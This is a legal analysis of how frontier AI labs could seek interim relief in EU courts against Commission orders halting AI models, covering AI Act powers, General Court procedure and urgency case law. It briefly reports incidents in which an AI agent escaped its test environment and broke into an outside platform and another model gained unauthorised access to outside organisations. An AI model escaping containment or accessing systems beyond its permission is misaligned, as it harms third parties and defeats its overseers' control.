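# Interim court relief against emergency halts of AI development in the EU

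## What could a halt order look like, and which court could suspend it?

Interim relief is a temporary court order that protects a party to a lawsuit until the court decides the case. Companies often ask for it when a public authority has ordered them to stop doing something and they think the order is unlawful. In the European Union (EU), a company that challenges an official order must normally obey it until judgment, which often takes more than a year. The company can lose that time even if it wins. If a judge suspends the order as interim relief, the company can continue the activity while the case runs.

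The subject became a practical one for AI in August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to take AI models off the European market. A *halt order* is a binding public order to stop training, testing, deploying or selling an AI model, for a fixed time or until further notice. No halt order under the EU's AI Act had become public by early December 2026. Predictions of how a court would treat one against a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) therefore have to be based on the legal texts and on orders in other industries, and much remains uncertain.

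### Suing does not suspend the order

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), bringing an action before the Court of Justice of the European Union does not suspend the act being challenged, but the Court may suspend it if it thinks the circumstances require it (European Union, 2016). A lab that challenges a halt order there must therefore keep complying unless the Court suspends the order.

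The EU courts presume that an EU act is lawful until the institution withdraws it or a court strikes it down, however serious its flaws seem to the company it affects. A company therefore cannot suspend a Commission decision just by challenging it in court. But the right to go to court does little good if the damage is done before a judge hears the case. *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, an article in *Common Market Law Review*, weighs the presumption of legality against the right to provisional protection. It describes suspension as an exception under strict conditions, but notes that recent case law has interpreted those conditions more flexibly.

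Article 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is broader than Article 278 and lets the Court order any interim measure it considers necessary. For a lab under a sales ban, suspension under Article 278 would normally be enough, because the lab could then sell again. Article 279 helps where suspension would achieve nothing. If the Commission has refused to lift an old restriction, for example, suspending the refusal leaves the restriction in place. Article 279 also allows partial relief. A judge who thought full suspension too risky could in principle let the lab keep serving its existing business customers but bar it from offering the model to new ones.

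The EU courts test a request for either kind of relief against three conditions:

- **Prima facie case:** the main action must rest on arguments serious enough to need full examination.
- **Urgency:** the applicant must show that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment unless it gets relief.
- **Balance of interests:** the harm from leaving the order in force must outweigh the harm from suspending it.

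An applicant that fails on any one of them loses.

### The two powers that come closest to a halt

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a separate chapter on *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter covers all frontier models. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because those models might cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

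Its heaviest tool in the Act itself is Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its obligations under the Act;
- mitigate a risk, where an evaluation of the model has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

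A restriction could keep certain versions or functions of a model out of Europe. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but the definitions are easy to apply to models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers the copies or access that customers already have. A recall would mean cutting off European accounts if the model runs on the lab's own servers, but it would probably achieve little if anyone can download the weights.

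A recall is the harshest measure on the list, yet it has the weakest conditions. It need only be necessary and appropriate, whereas the Commission needs an evaluation and a substantiated concern before it can demand mitigation of a systemic risk. A lab would argue that proportionality, which binds every EU institution, requires at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder step. That seems the better reading, but no court has had the opportunity to adopt it.

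The Commission might argue that a court cannot yet suspend an Article 93 "request", because the EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. That argument looks weak. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry out an Article 93 measure up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is in effect an order.

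Article 93 also lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this mechanism to settlements in EU competition law. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission could skip it in an emergency, but the provider would still have some right to a hearing. A recital of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, extends to model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on market surveillance. These include at least ten working days to comment before a measure, unless urgency makes that impossible. In that case, the authority hears the provider as soon as it can afterwards and reviews the measure promptly.

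The other power is newer and fits an emergency better. It is in Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules for evaluating models and fining their providers. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026 on the basis of Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act (whether those articles can support a power to halt a model is open to challenge), and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives 10 August as the date on which it entered into force. Under Article 5(3) the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, including a measure that keeps a model off the market. It has to satisfy these requirements:

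- It acts by formal decision, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine.
- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, to safety or to another public interest that the AI Act covers.
- It has made a prima facie finding that the provider infringed the Act.

The Commission only has to find an infringement "prima facie", meaning on a first look and well short of proof. This is separate from the prima facie case that the lab must later make in court, although a judge could have both in the same file.

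Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration and has no rule on renewal, so the Commission could perhaps write an order that runs until further notice. Read literally, it also lets the Commission issue an order only before it opens fine proceedings, and there is no matching power for the period after. More important for a lab that needs to act quickly, the safeguards elsewhere in the regulation apply at the later stage. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and it gets access to the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. A lab under an Article 5(3) order might therefore have to apply to the court without having seen the file against it.

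The main difference between the two powers is speed. Christoph describes the Commission's tools as a sequence that escalates from information requests (Article 91) through evaluations of the model (Article 92) to measures (Article 93). The text of Article 5(3) does not require the Commission to have taken any of the earlier steps, so officials would use it if a frontier model suddenly did something alarming.

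### An order about the market, not about training

Both powers concern supply. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the AI Act's definition of "making available on the market", which covers any system or model that a company supplies to the EU market as part of its business, even for free. The definition therefore includes free chat accounts, but not training runs or a lab's use of its own model in its California offices.

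The Commission's power covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, what an order can achieve depends heavily on where the work is done, and a July 2026 document from the Council of the European Union places the development of frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU. An order from the Commission could therefore end an American lab's European sales immediately without stopping its next training run.

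A broader order is conceivable. The measures in Article 5(3) "include" a market ban, so the list is open, and the phrase "mitigation measures" in Article 93 is loose enough that it might cover a pause in testing. But the Commission would find such an order much harder to defend than a ban on sales in Europe, because the order would concern activity on another continent and lawyers already dispute how the Act applies to unreleased models.

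A ban on selling AI models in Europe would not have prevented either of the incidents that prompted the discussion, because both happened during testing. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

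Under the most likely kind of order, a lab would lose time on the European market, and interim relief could restore its access to that market. A lab that trains its models in Virginia cannot argue before a judge in Luxembourg that such an order has stopped its research.

### Three routes to a judge

Which court can suspend a halt order depends on who issued it. If a national authority issued it, the court also depends on why the lab says the order is unlawful.

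| Order | Reason for the challenge | Court | Rules for suspension | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission decision | Any | General Court of the EU, in Luxembourg | Articles 278 and 279 TFEU and the three conditions | The Commission uses Article 5(3) to keep a new frontier model off the EU market. The lab says that it has infringed nothing. |
| National measure | The EU act beneath it is invalid | National court | EU conditions | A national authority bans an image app under the AI Act's prohibition of "nudification". The app's maker says that the prohibition itself violates fundamental rights. |
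| National measure | Any other | National court | National rules | The same authority bans the same app. The maker says that the app cannot produce such images and that the authority got its facts wrong. |

Companies bring actions against EU institutions in the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. A frontier lab would most likely bring its case there. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the EU's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, as well as AI systems from the same company or group as the underlying model. It would therefore oversee both a lab's model and an assistant the lab builds on it. National authorities oversee most other AI systems.

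The two national routes differ because only the Court of Justice can declare an EU act invalid. A national judge who seriously doubts the act's validity sends the Court a question, called a *preliminary reference*, and may suspend the national measure in the meantime only on the conditions the Court set in *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta*. If nobody questions the EU act, the judge applies national rules on urgent relief, which vary between member states.

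The image app is a current example. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026, and national authorities enforce it together with the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Other national powers in the Act will matter later. Under one of them, summarised in the European Commission's *Article 83*, the national authority restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws a high-risk AI system if the provider does not fix a formal defect, such as a missing declaration of conformity. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the main duties for high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, so disputes over most of those formalities are still some way off.

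A frontier lab could still end up in a national court if a member state acted under its own public-safety law, or if an authority took action against a company that resells access to the lab's model. But a lab that received the Commission's decision itself may not be able to avoid the EU courts in Luxembourg by challenging a later national measure instead.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it began by sending companies letters requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since he writes as a representative of model providers and describes the requests in some detail, including their heading, "Simple request for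 information". One set of letters concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies.

The first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents came on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's daily press briefing. The spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the remark from the news agency AFP and judges a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. That seems fair, since Regnier was describing powers already in Article 93 and announced no measure against anyone.

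The Commission convened its panel of independent scientists on 9 October for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Around the same time Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Five days after the meeting, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin, who had not independently verified the Euronews report, relays its account that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

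More questions followed on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the labs had answered the first round and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that, when asked what might come next, she said that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. Press reports had already been using the word "investigation" for weeks, but the formal opening of proceedings is a separate legal step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions cover the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the labs have since changed in their safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to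 monitor.

Uuk's newsletter of 24 November also describes an open letter from several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the rest of the Commission's powers, up to removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission had shown no public sign of being close to doing so. The latest step on record is the nudification ban of 2 December, which the Commission accompanied with questions to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, a different law. By then, no Article 93 measure and no Article 5(3) decision against a frontier lab had become public.

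A lab would probably see an Article 93 recall coming well in advance, because an evaluation and a dialogue would come first. An Article 5(3) decision could arrive with very little warning, and the lab's lawyers would then have to start work on an application to the General Court the same day.

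## How does an application to the General Court run, and how long does it take?

The lab's lawyers would have to write two documents. The first opens the main action, a lawsuit in the General Court to annul the halt order, and the second is a request to suspend the order. Articles 156 to 161 of the Court's Rules of Procedure set out the procedure (General Court, 2024). Under Article 156, the Court can consider a request for suspension only if the applicant has challenged the order in a main action. The lab can file both documents on the same day.

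Under EU law, a lab cannot seek interim relief, including suspension, before it brings the main action. *The availability of interim measures before the General Court* describes this limitation as open to question. A lab still in a structured dialogue under Article 93, or one that has only heard a Commission spokesman mention recalls, has no order to challenge yet. Its lawyers can already start drafting, and probably should, because the judge may decide on little more than the first filing.

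### From filing to order

The General Court's practice rules require an application for suspension to be understandable without reading the main application. It should not normally exceed 25 pages. The lab must summarise its legal arguments, name the exact measure it wants, explain why the matter is urgent and attach all its evidence. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo (2023), in *Practicalities & Pitfalls of Interim Measures by EU Courts*, warn that many applications fail purely on procedure or because they are poorly substantiated. For example, a request for suspension made inside the main application fails automatically. There is no deadline for requesting suspension while the main action is pending, but a judge may take a late request as a sign that the matter is not urgent.

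A single judge normally decides the application, usually the President of the General Court. According to Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo, the President may refer a complex or high-profile case to a larger group of judges, and the first halt of a frontier model might well qualify. The judge sends the application to the Commission and sets a deadline for its written observations, typically two weeks. Neither side has a right to a hearing. In the General Court's *Mazepin v Council* (2024), a case about EU sanctions against a Russian racing driver, the Vice-President received the Council's observations after 19 days and decided without a hearing.

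*Facebook Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20 R) shows how the weeks can add up. The Commission was investigating Facebook's data practices under competition law. On 4 May 2020 it ordered the company to hand over every internal document that contained certain search terms, some of them as common as "big question" and "for free", or face a possible penalty of €8 million a day. Facebook objected that the terms would also catch medical reports and family correspondence. The order of the General Court (2020) records what happened next:

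- **15 July:** Facebook files the main action and the application for suspension.
- **24 July:** The President suspends the Commission's decision provisionally.
- **6 August:** The Commission files its observations.
- **10 August:** Facebook agrees to hand over 645,459 of the 729,417 documents, which leaves 83,958 in dispute.
- **2 September:** The parties attend an informal meeting.
- **8 to 17 September:** Facebook proposes a special procedure for the remaining documents and the Commission comments on it.
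- **29 October:** The President decides the application, 106 days after Facebook filed it.

Facebook won only in part. The President found urgency for documents that contained sensitive personal data, because once officials had read them, no later judgment could undo that. He rejected the company's other arguments for urgency, such as the risk that the documents would be disclosed to competitors or used in American lawsuits, partly because Commission staff are bound by secrecy and partly because Facebook had not shown that the harm was likely. His order suspended the Commission's decision for the sensitive documents until the two sides had set up a virtual data room, where a few officials would examine them with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present.

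Much of the 106 days therefore went on narrowing the dispute. A lab might find that worthwhile, since the judge would have more options if the two sides had already worked out, say, which customers could keep access and who would monitor the model. But Facebook could take the time to negotiate because it already had a provisional suspension, whereas a lab without one would be negotiating while its model was off the market.

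### After the order

Under Article 158, the judge must give reasons and may make the suspension conditional on the applicant providing financial security. The suspension lasts until the final judgment unless the order sets an earlier date, and the order does not bind the court in the main action.

Either party can ask the judge to change or cancel the order if circumstances change (Article 159). An applicant that lost can apply again on the basis of new facts (Article 160). These rules could be used more often in AI cases than in most others because AI models change so quickly. A lab that had lost could reapply with a patched model and new test results. The Commission could ask the judge to change or cancel the order if a model returned to the market and caused another incident.

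A suspension covers only the order that the lab has challenged, which could be a serious problem if the Commission kept issuing new ones. The racing driver Nikita Mazepin obtained a suspension in December 2023, and on 20 March 2024 the General Court annulled the sanctions decisions he had challenged. But the Council had renewed the sanctions eight days earlier, on the same grounds and evidence, so he had to start a new action and file a new application in May. Article 5(3) has no rule on renewal, so the Commission could perhaps do something similar with a series of short halt orders, and the lab would have to go back to court each time.

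The losing side can appeal to the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The time limit is two months and ten days, according to Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo. Such appeals are rare. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* record four in 2025 and 12 in 2024, including appeals about who may join a case. The Commission appealed after Amazon won a partial suspension of its duties under the Digital Services Act in September 2023, and the Vice-President overturned the suspension about six months later. A lab that wins in the General Court could therefore put its model back on sale and then have to withdraw it again.

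### Provisional orders

Article 157(2) allows the President to grant the request before the other side has submitted anything. Lawyers sometimes call this "interim interim" relief. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented Facebook, used the phrase for the order of 24 July 2020. An applicant that wants such relief should say so on the first page of the application. The President can change or cancel a provisional order at any time, even if nobody asks. Facebook's order was to last until the President decided the application for suspension, which happened 97 days later.

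The article contains no test for when to make such an order, but the Facebook case suggests one. The company had to hand over the documents by 27 July, three days after the President acted. A Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2020) quotes his reasoning that disclosure before he could rule would have made any later suspension pointless. According to Brick Court Chambers, he also noted that the material did not appear, at first sight, to have any link with the investigation, so he had taken at least a quick look at the merits.

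The Commission told the court in writing that same day that the provisional order was no longer necessary, because it had agreed to extend the deadline until five days after the ruling on suspension. In this kind of informal standstill, the judge asks the institution to hold off, and no order is needed if it agrees. The practice is common enough that Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo describe it as an alternative to a provisional order.

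Neither solution fits a halt order well. Facebook faced a single irreversible event, whereas a lab under a sales ban loses business every day, so a suspension in week eight would still help for the remaining weeks. The President would therefore have less reason to act before hearing the Commission. He would also be putting a model back on the market after reading only the lab's account of its risks. A standstill seems even less likely, since the Commission would have to pause a measure it had just justified as urgent.

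The lab would have its best chance of a provisional order if the halt set a deadline for an irreversible step. For example, if a recall required the lab to delete its customers' fine-tuned versions of the model within ten days, the case would look much more like Facebook's. For an ordinary sales ban, the President could instead shorten the Commission's time to reply from two weeks to a few days.

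### Is an Article 93 "request" open to challenge?

According to Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo, the judge who decides on suspension only checks briefly that the main action is not *manifestly* inadmissible. That low threshold would help a lab if the Commission argued that an Article 93 "request" is not a binding act.

In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge an act if it has binding legal effects that change the company's legal position, and that the form of the act is in principle irrelevant. An interim measure under Article 5(3) would easily pass this test, since the Commission has to adopt it as a formal decision. An Article 93 measure should pass too, because a company can be fined for ignoring it.

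In competition law, by comparison, the Commission can ask for information either by "simple request" or by decision, and Facebook had received a decision. The company feared that American courts would treat its disclosure as voluntary and therefore as a waiver of legal privilege. The President replied that the disclosure was not voluntary, because Facebook was acting under a legally binding decision backed by periodic penalties. He was discussing harm, not admissibility, so his reasoning supports the lab only indirectly. Still, if the threat of a penalty compels a company to hand over documents, it would be odd to treat a company as free to choose when it faces a fine for keeping a model on sale.

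The Commission's best reply would be that the request is only a preparatory step. If it later fined the lab for non-compliance, the lab could challenge the fine and argue then that the request was unlawful. But a company would then have to defy a recall and risk a fine to get its case before a judge. The General Court would probably reject the Commission's argument, and a judge hearing the application for suspension would have good reason to leave the question to the main action.

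If the AI Office only wrote to a lab suggesting that it delay a release, without invoking Article 93 or mentioning a fine, the lab would have no act to challenge if it complied, however much the delay harmed it. Many halts could happen this way, since both sides usually have reasons to avoid a public fight.

Customers would have more difficulty challenging the order than the lab would. A European start-up that built its product on the banned model would not have received the order, so it would normally have to prove that the order concerns it directly and individually. The EU courts interpret "individually" strictly.

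### Speeding up the main action instead

A lab can also ask the General Court to decide the main action faster, under the *expedited procedure* in Articles 151 to 155. When it files the action, it makes the request in a separate document that explains why the case is particularly urgent. The court then hears the other side and decides whether to grant the request.

The expedited procedure gives the Commission one month to file its defence instead of two. The parties normally exchange written pleadings only once, the case takes priority over others, and the court holds a hearing soon afterwards. In return, the lab has to keep its main application short, normally to no more than 25 pages under the practice rules. The rules also recommend that the lab mark any arguments that the court should consider only if it refuses to expedite the case. A refusal does the lab little harm, since the Commission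 just gets the usual two months for its defence.

The main advantage is that the lab does not have to prove serious and irreparable harm. It also gets a final answer, which would be worth more to investors and customers than a suspension that could end at any time. But the halt order stays in force until the judgment.

The procedure suits legal disputes better than factual ones. If the lab mainly argues that the AI Act does not allow the Commission to create the power in Article 5(3), the judges can decide that from a few legal texts. If the dispute is about whether the model can help someone build a weapon, the court may need expert evidence, and one round of short pleadings might not be enough.

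A lab can request both suspension and the expedited procedure, as TikTok's owner ByteDance did. In exceptional circumstances, the court can also expedite a case on its own initiative, as it did for the broadcaster RT France. However, the Commission could cite the expedited procedure as a reason to refuse suspension, because suspension depends on harm before the main judgment, and an earlier judgment leaves less time for that harm to occur.

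### How long it takes

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* put the average length of all proceedings closed in 2025 at 18.9 months, or 16.0 months if 404 nearly identical pension cases are counted as one. The General Court received 40 applications for interim measures that year and closed 39, but the commentary on the figures gives no average duration for them. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo estimate that these take "several weeks or a couple of months".

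Individual cases are therefore a better guide. The table counts days from the filing of the case.

| Case | What the applicant wanted to suspend | Filed | Ruling on suspension | Days | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Ireland v Commission | An order to hand over internal documents | 15 July 2020 | 29 October 2020: granted in part | 106 (provisional order after 9) | Main action dismissed after almost three years |
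| RT France v Council | A ban on broadcasting in the EU | March 2022 | March 2022: refused | about 20 | Expedited judgment in July 2022, after about 140 days: action dismissed |
| Amazon v Commission | Duties under the Digital Services Act | July 2023 | September 2023: granted in part | about 85 | Suspension overturned on appeal in March 2024, after about 265 days |
| ByteDance v Commission | Its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act | November 2023 | February 2024: refused | about 85 | Expedited judgment in July 2024, after about eight months: action dismissed |
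| Poland v Council | The provisional application of a trade agreement | 10 May 2026 | 29 September 2026: refused | 142 | Main action still pending at the time of the ruling |

Mazepin's application took 64 days. The median for the five General Court cases, including his, is about 85 days, somewhat longer than the lawyers' estimate. But these are prominent cases, and simpler ones may well go faster.

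RT France is the closest match for a lab under a sales ban, because the EU had taken the broadcaster off the air and it was losing its audience with every day of delay. It is also by far the fastest case in the table, which is some evidence that the court moves faster when a company is already shut out of the market, although a single case from the first weeks of a war cannot prove much.

*Poland v Council* (C-460/26 R) is the slowest, and it went to the Court of Justice because a member state was suing the Council. Poland wanted to stop the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, which had applied provisionally since 1 May 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026) summarises the order. Poland argued that the Council had acted unlawfully, that imported food could endanger health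 and the environment, and that European farmers would lose income. The Vice-President answered that possible unlawfulness does not by itself prove serious and irreparable damage, that the imports have to meet EU safety rules, and that Poland had submitted no specific information about farmers' finances. The Vice-President therefore dismissed the application without considering the strength of Poland's case or the balance of interests.

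The agreement stayed in force for the 142 days the court took to decide, so even an application that fails for lack of evidence can take months. A lab should have its financial records and customer contracts ready when it files, since it might not be able to add them later.

Facebook's nine days came after its lawyers had had plenty of time to prepare, since it filed 72 days after the Commission's decision. A lab whose model had just gone off the market would want to file within days. A Commission order halting a model for a fixed 60 days would have expired before the ruling on suspension in every case above except RT France's.

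## Can a frontier lab show serious and irreparable harm?

A lab whose model is taken off the European market loses sales, but the EU courts seldom accept lost sales as grounds for urgency. Türk (2025), in *Interim relief*, considers urgency, unlike the prima facie case, particularly difficult to establish when commercial interests are at stake. RT France, ByteDance and Poland all failed to establish it.

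### What the lab has to prove

The lab must prove urgency. Harm counts as irreparable only if neither the final judgment nor later compensation can remedy it.

*European Commission v Pilkington Group Ltd* (2013), a Court of Justice order about a glassmaker's business secrets, explains how likely the harm has to be. A company must show that the harm is foreseeable "with a sufficient degree of probability" and prove the facts behind that forecast, but it does not have to prove that the harm is absolutely certain. A lab could ask the judge to infer that its business customers will leave during a ban, but it would have to prove how many have given notice and when the other contracts run out.

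In the ByteDance case, the President of the General Court required "specific and precise information, supported by detailed documentation". For a lab, that probably means accounts, revenue by country, cash forecasts and customer contracts.

The harm must also be the applicant's own. Pilkington wanted to stop the Commission from publishing details that could identify employees involved in a cartel, but the judge at first instance refused because the company had not shown that it needed this to protect its own interests. According to HSF Kramer's *Handle with care sensitive personal data in antitrust investigations* (2020), Facebook argued in 2020 that exposing its employees' private data would damage its own reputation, and the President agreed. A lab relying on the trouble a ban causes for European hospitals or start-ups would have to explain how that trouble harms the lab itself.

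Finally, the harm must result from the order being challenged. ByteDance feared that the Commission would make it publish too much about how TikTok profiles its users. The President called this hypothetical, because any breach of confidentiality could come only from later decisions, which ByteDance could challenge separately. If a lab under a 60-day ban argued that the Commission might extend the ban, the President would probably call that harm hypothetical too.

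### Why lost money usually fails

The EU courts treat financial harm as irreparable only in exceptional circumstances. A company that gets an order annulled can sue the EU for damages under Articles 268 and 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If an unlawful ban costs a lab €300 million in subscriptions, the lab can in theory recover that amount.

In practice, a lab might recover nothing, because to win damages it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. That is much harder than proving that a decision was unlawful, especially if officials acted in an emergency. In Pilkington, however, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice held that damages are always uncertain at the interim stage and that this uncertainty does not make a loss irreparable. The rule is harsh on a company with a good case for annulment and a poor one for damages, but the judge who hears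 a lab's application would almost certainly follow it.

There are exceptions, which the President listed in the ByteDance order:

- **Survival:** without relief, the company's financial viability would be in danger before the final judgment.
- **Market share:** the company would lose a substantial share of its market. The President also expected ByteDance to show that it could not make up the lost ground later.
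- **Unquantifiable loss:** nobody could put a figure on the harm even after it had happened, so a claim for damages could not repair it.

The judge measures the loss against the company's size and turnover and, where relevant, considers the group it belongs to. A rich parent can keep a subsidiary in business until judgment and usually has good reason to. If the judge ignored the group, a company could run its European business through a subsidiary with almost no money and then plead that the subsidiary was about to fail. Google's AI business could hardly argue that a halt threatened its survival, since Alphabet could fund it. An independent lab has no such parent, but the judge might still ask whether its largest shareholders would pay to keep it in business.

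### How RT France and ByteDance lost

RT France faced a total ban on broadcasting in the EU when it went to court. ByteDance faced much milder restrictions, because the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms, would only limit how it ran TikTok. The table is based on the ByteDance order and, for RT France, on Cabrera Blázquez (2022), *European Court of Justice rejects RT France's urgent application*.

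| Applicant | Harm it pleaded | The President's answer |
|---|---|---|
| RT France | Economic and financial loss | Money can normally repair this, and RT France supplied no figures. |
| RT France | Damage to its reputation | Interim relief does not repair harm that has already happened. Annulment would be sufficient reparation. |
| RT France | A news service could not work for a long time, which is especially serious in a democracy | RT France did not explain how far this harm would affect RT France itself. |
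| ByteDance | Rivals would learn how TikTok profiles its users | The law requires only a public overview, which ByteDance writes itself and from which it can leave out business secrets. |
| ByteDance | Limits on the use of TikTok data would keep it out of a new market while that market tipped towards others | The claim rested on assumptions, such as that users would refuse consent, and ByteDance gave almost no figures. |
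| ByteDance | Nobody could calculate the loss | ByteDance had produced an estimate of it. |

RT France lost even though its activity in the EU had stopped completely. That is worrying for a lab, because a total ban evidently does not prove urgency by itself. But RT France filed no figures, which made its application easy to reject. A lab that filed detailed accounts could at least make the judge address them.

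A lab would face the same problem as ByteDance did with its estimate. A large figure helps show that a loss is serious, but it is also evidence that a court could calculate damages. A lab would do better to split the claim, giving exact figures for lost subscriptions and explaining separately why nobody could value, for example, the usage data that would have improved its next model.

The President made two further points against ByteDance. The court had already agreed to expedite the main action, so rivals had less time to occupy the market. ByteDance had also never asked the Commission for a suspension, which the DMA allows when an obligation threatens the economic viability of a company's European operations. A judge hearing a lab's application might similarly ask whether the lab had first offered the Commission a narrower measure, such as switching off the dangerous function.

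### Secrets get better treatment

Companies have had more success when an EU body was about to disclose their secrets. In 2008 the Commission fined Pilkington €370 million for its part in a car-glass cartel. It later planned to publish a fuller version of the decision imposing the fine, with customer names, numbers of parts supplied and price calculations. In March 2013 the President of the General Court stopped most of the publication. He reasoned that publication could destroy the company's fundamental rights to professional secrecy and to an effective remedy, which would be irreparable harm in itself.

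The Commission appealed, and the Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected that reasoning. He accepted that a breach of some rights, such as the ban on torture, may be irreparable by its nature, but the applicant must still show that the breach is likely in its own case. For business secrets, the harm depends on how valuable the information is to the company and how useful it is to others. He still found Pilkington's harm irreparable, because nobody could know how many customers, competitors, suppliers and analysts would read the information or what they would do with it, so nobody could calculate the loss.

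The drug companies AbbVie and InterMune had won similar orders in April 2013 that kept the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing their clinical data. The Court of Justice had left Pilkington's suspension in place, but set these orders aside and sent the cases back to the General Court. Taylor Wessing's *Publication of and access to clinical-trial data* reports the same objection to arguing from fundamental rights in the abstract. According to BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing*, the General Court had to look at the information itself to decide how likely irreparable harm was.

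Taylor Wessing notes that in 2017 the Court of Justice upheld interim orders against the EMA for the first time, including one concerning the drug company PTC Therapeutics. The judge at first instance had gone further than he needed to and suggested, according to Brick Court Chambers, that the serious-and-irreparable-harm test should not apply to allegedly confidential information at all. That view has not prevailed. FRA's *CJEU Cases C-65/18 P(R) and C-65/18 P(R)-P / Order* reproduces a 2018 order that repeats the rule from Pilkington, and the President applied the ordinary test to ByteDance's confidential information in 2024.

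These cases would not help a lab put its model back on the market, because a sales ban does not disclose any information. But if the Commission planned to publish its decision with test results that revealed how the model works, the lab might use them to get the publication suspended while the ban stayed in force.

### Google's application over search data

Google is now testing the argument that disclosure causes serious and irreparable harm. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered it under the DMA to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. Google challenged the order at the end of September and asked the General Court to suspend it. A Google spokesperson said the obligation "risks serious harm to the privacy of European users" (Reuters, 30 September, carried by CNA).

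Google argues that poor anonymisation could expose the illnesses and relationship problems people type into search engines. Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reports that the Commission's safeguards leave out exact times, make locations less precise, and let Google filter out very long or unusual queries. *Război juridic între Comisia Europeană și Google pe datele utilizatorilor* (Moise, 2026) adds that before giving a company access, Google may check whether doing so would create serious security or data-protection risks.

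Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) argues that Google may have a stronger case than ByteDance, because Google is challenging a few specific obligations and cannot get the data back once it has shared them. Both points seem right. But the harm Google pleads in public falls on its users. To satisfy the test, Google would have to link that harm to itself, perhaps through its reputation, as Facebook did. It would also need evidence that someone could identify real people in the data despite the safeguards, since invoking the right to privacy is not enough.

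No ruling on the application was public by early December 2026. The sharing obligation starts in January 2027, so the President has a reason to rule or make a provisional order before then. If Google wins because shared data cannot be recalled, the precedent would do little to help a lab under a sales ban. It would help more if the President accepted that a company's position in AI search is hard to recover once rivals have caught up.

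### A lighter test for companies that lose a tender

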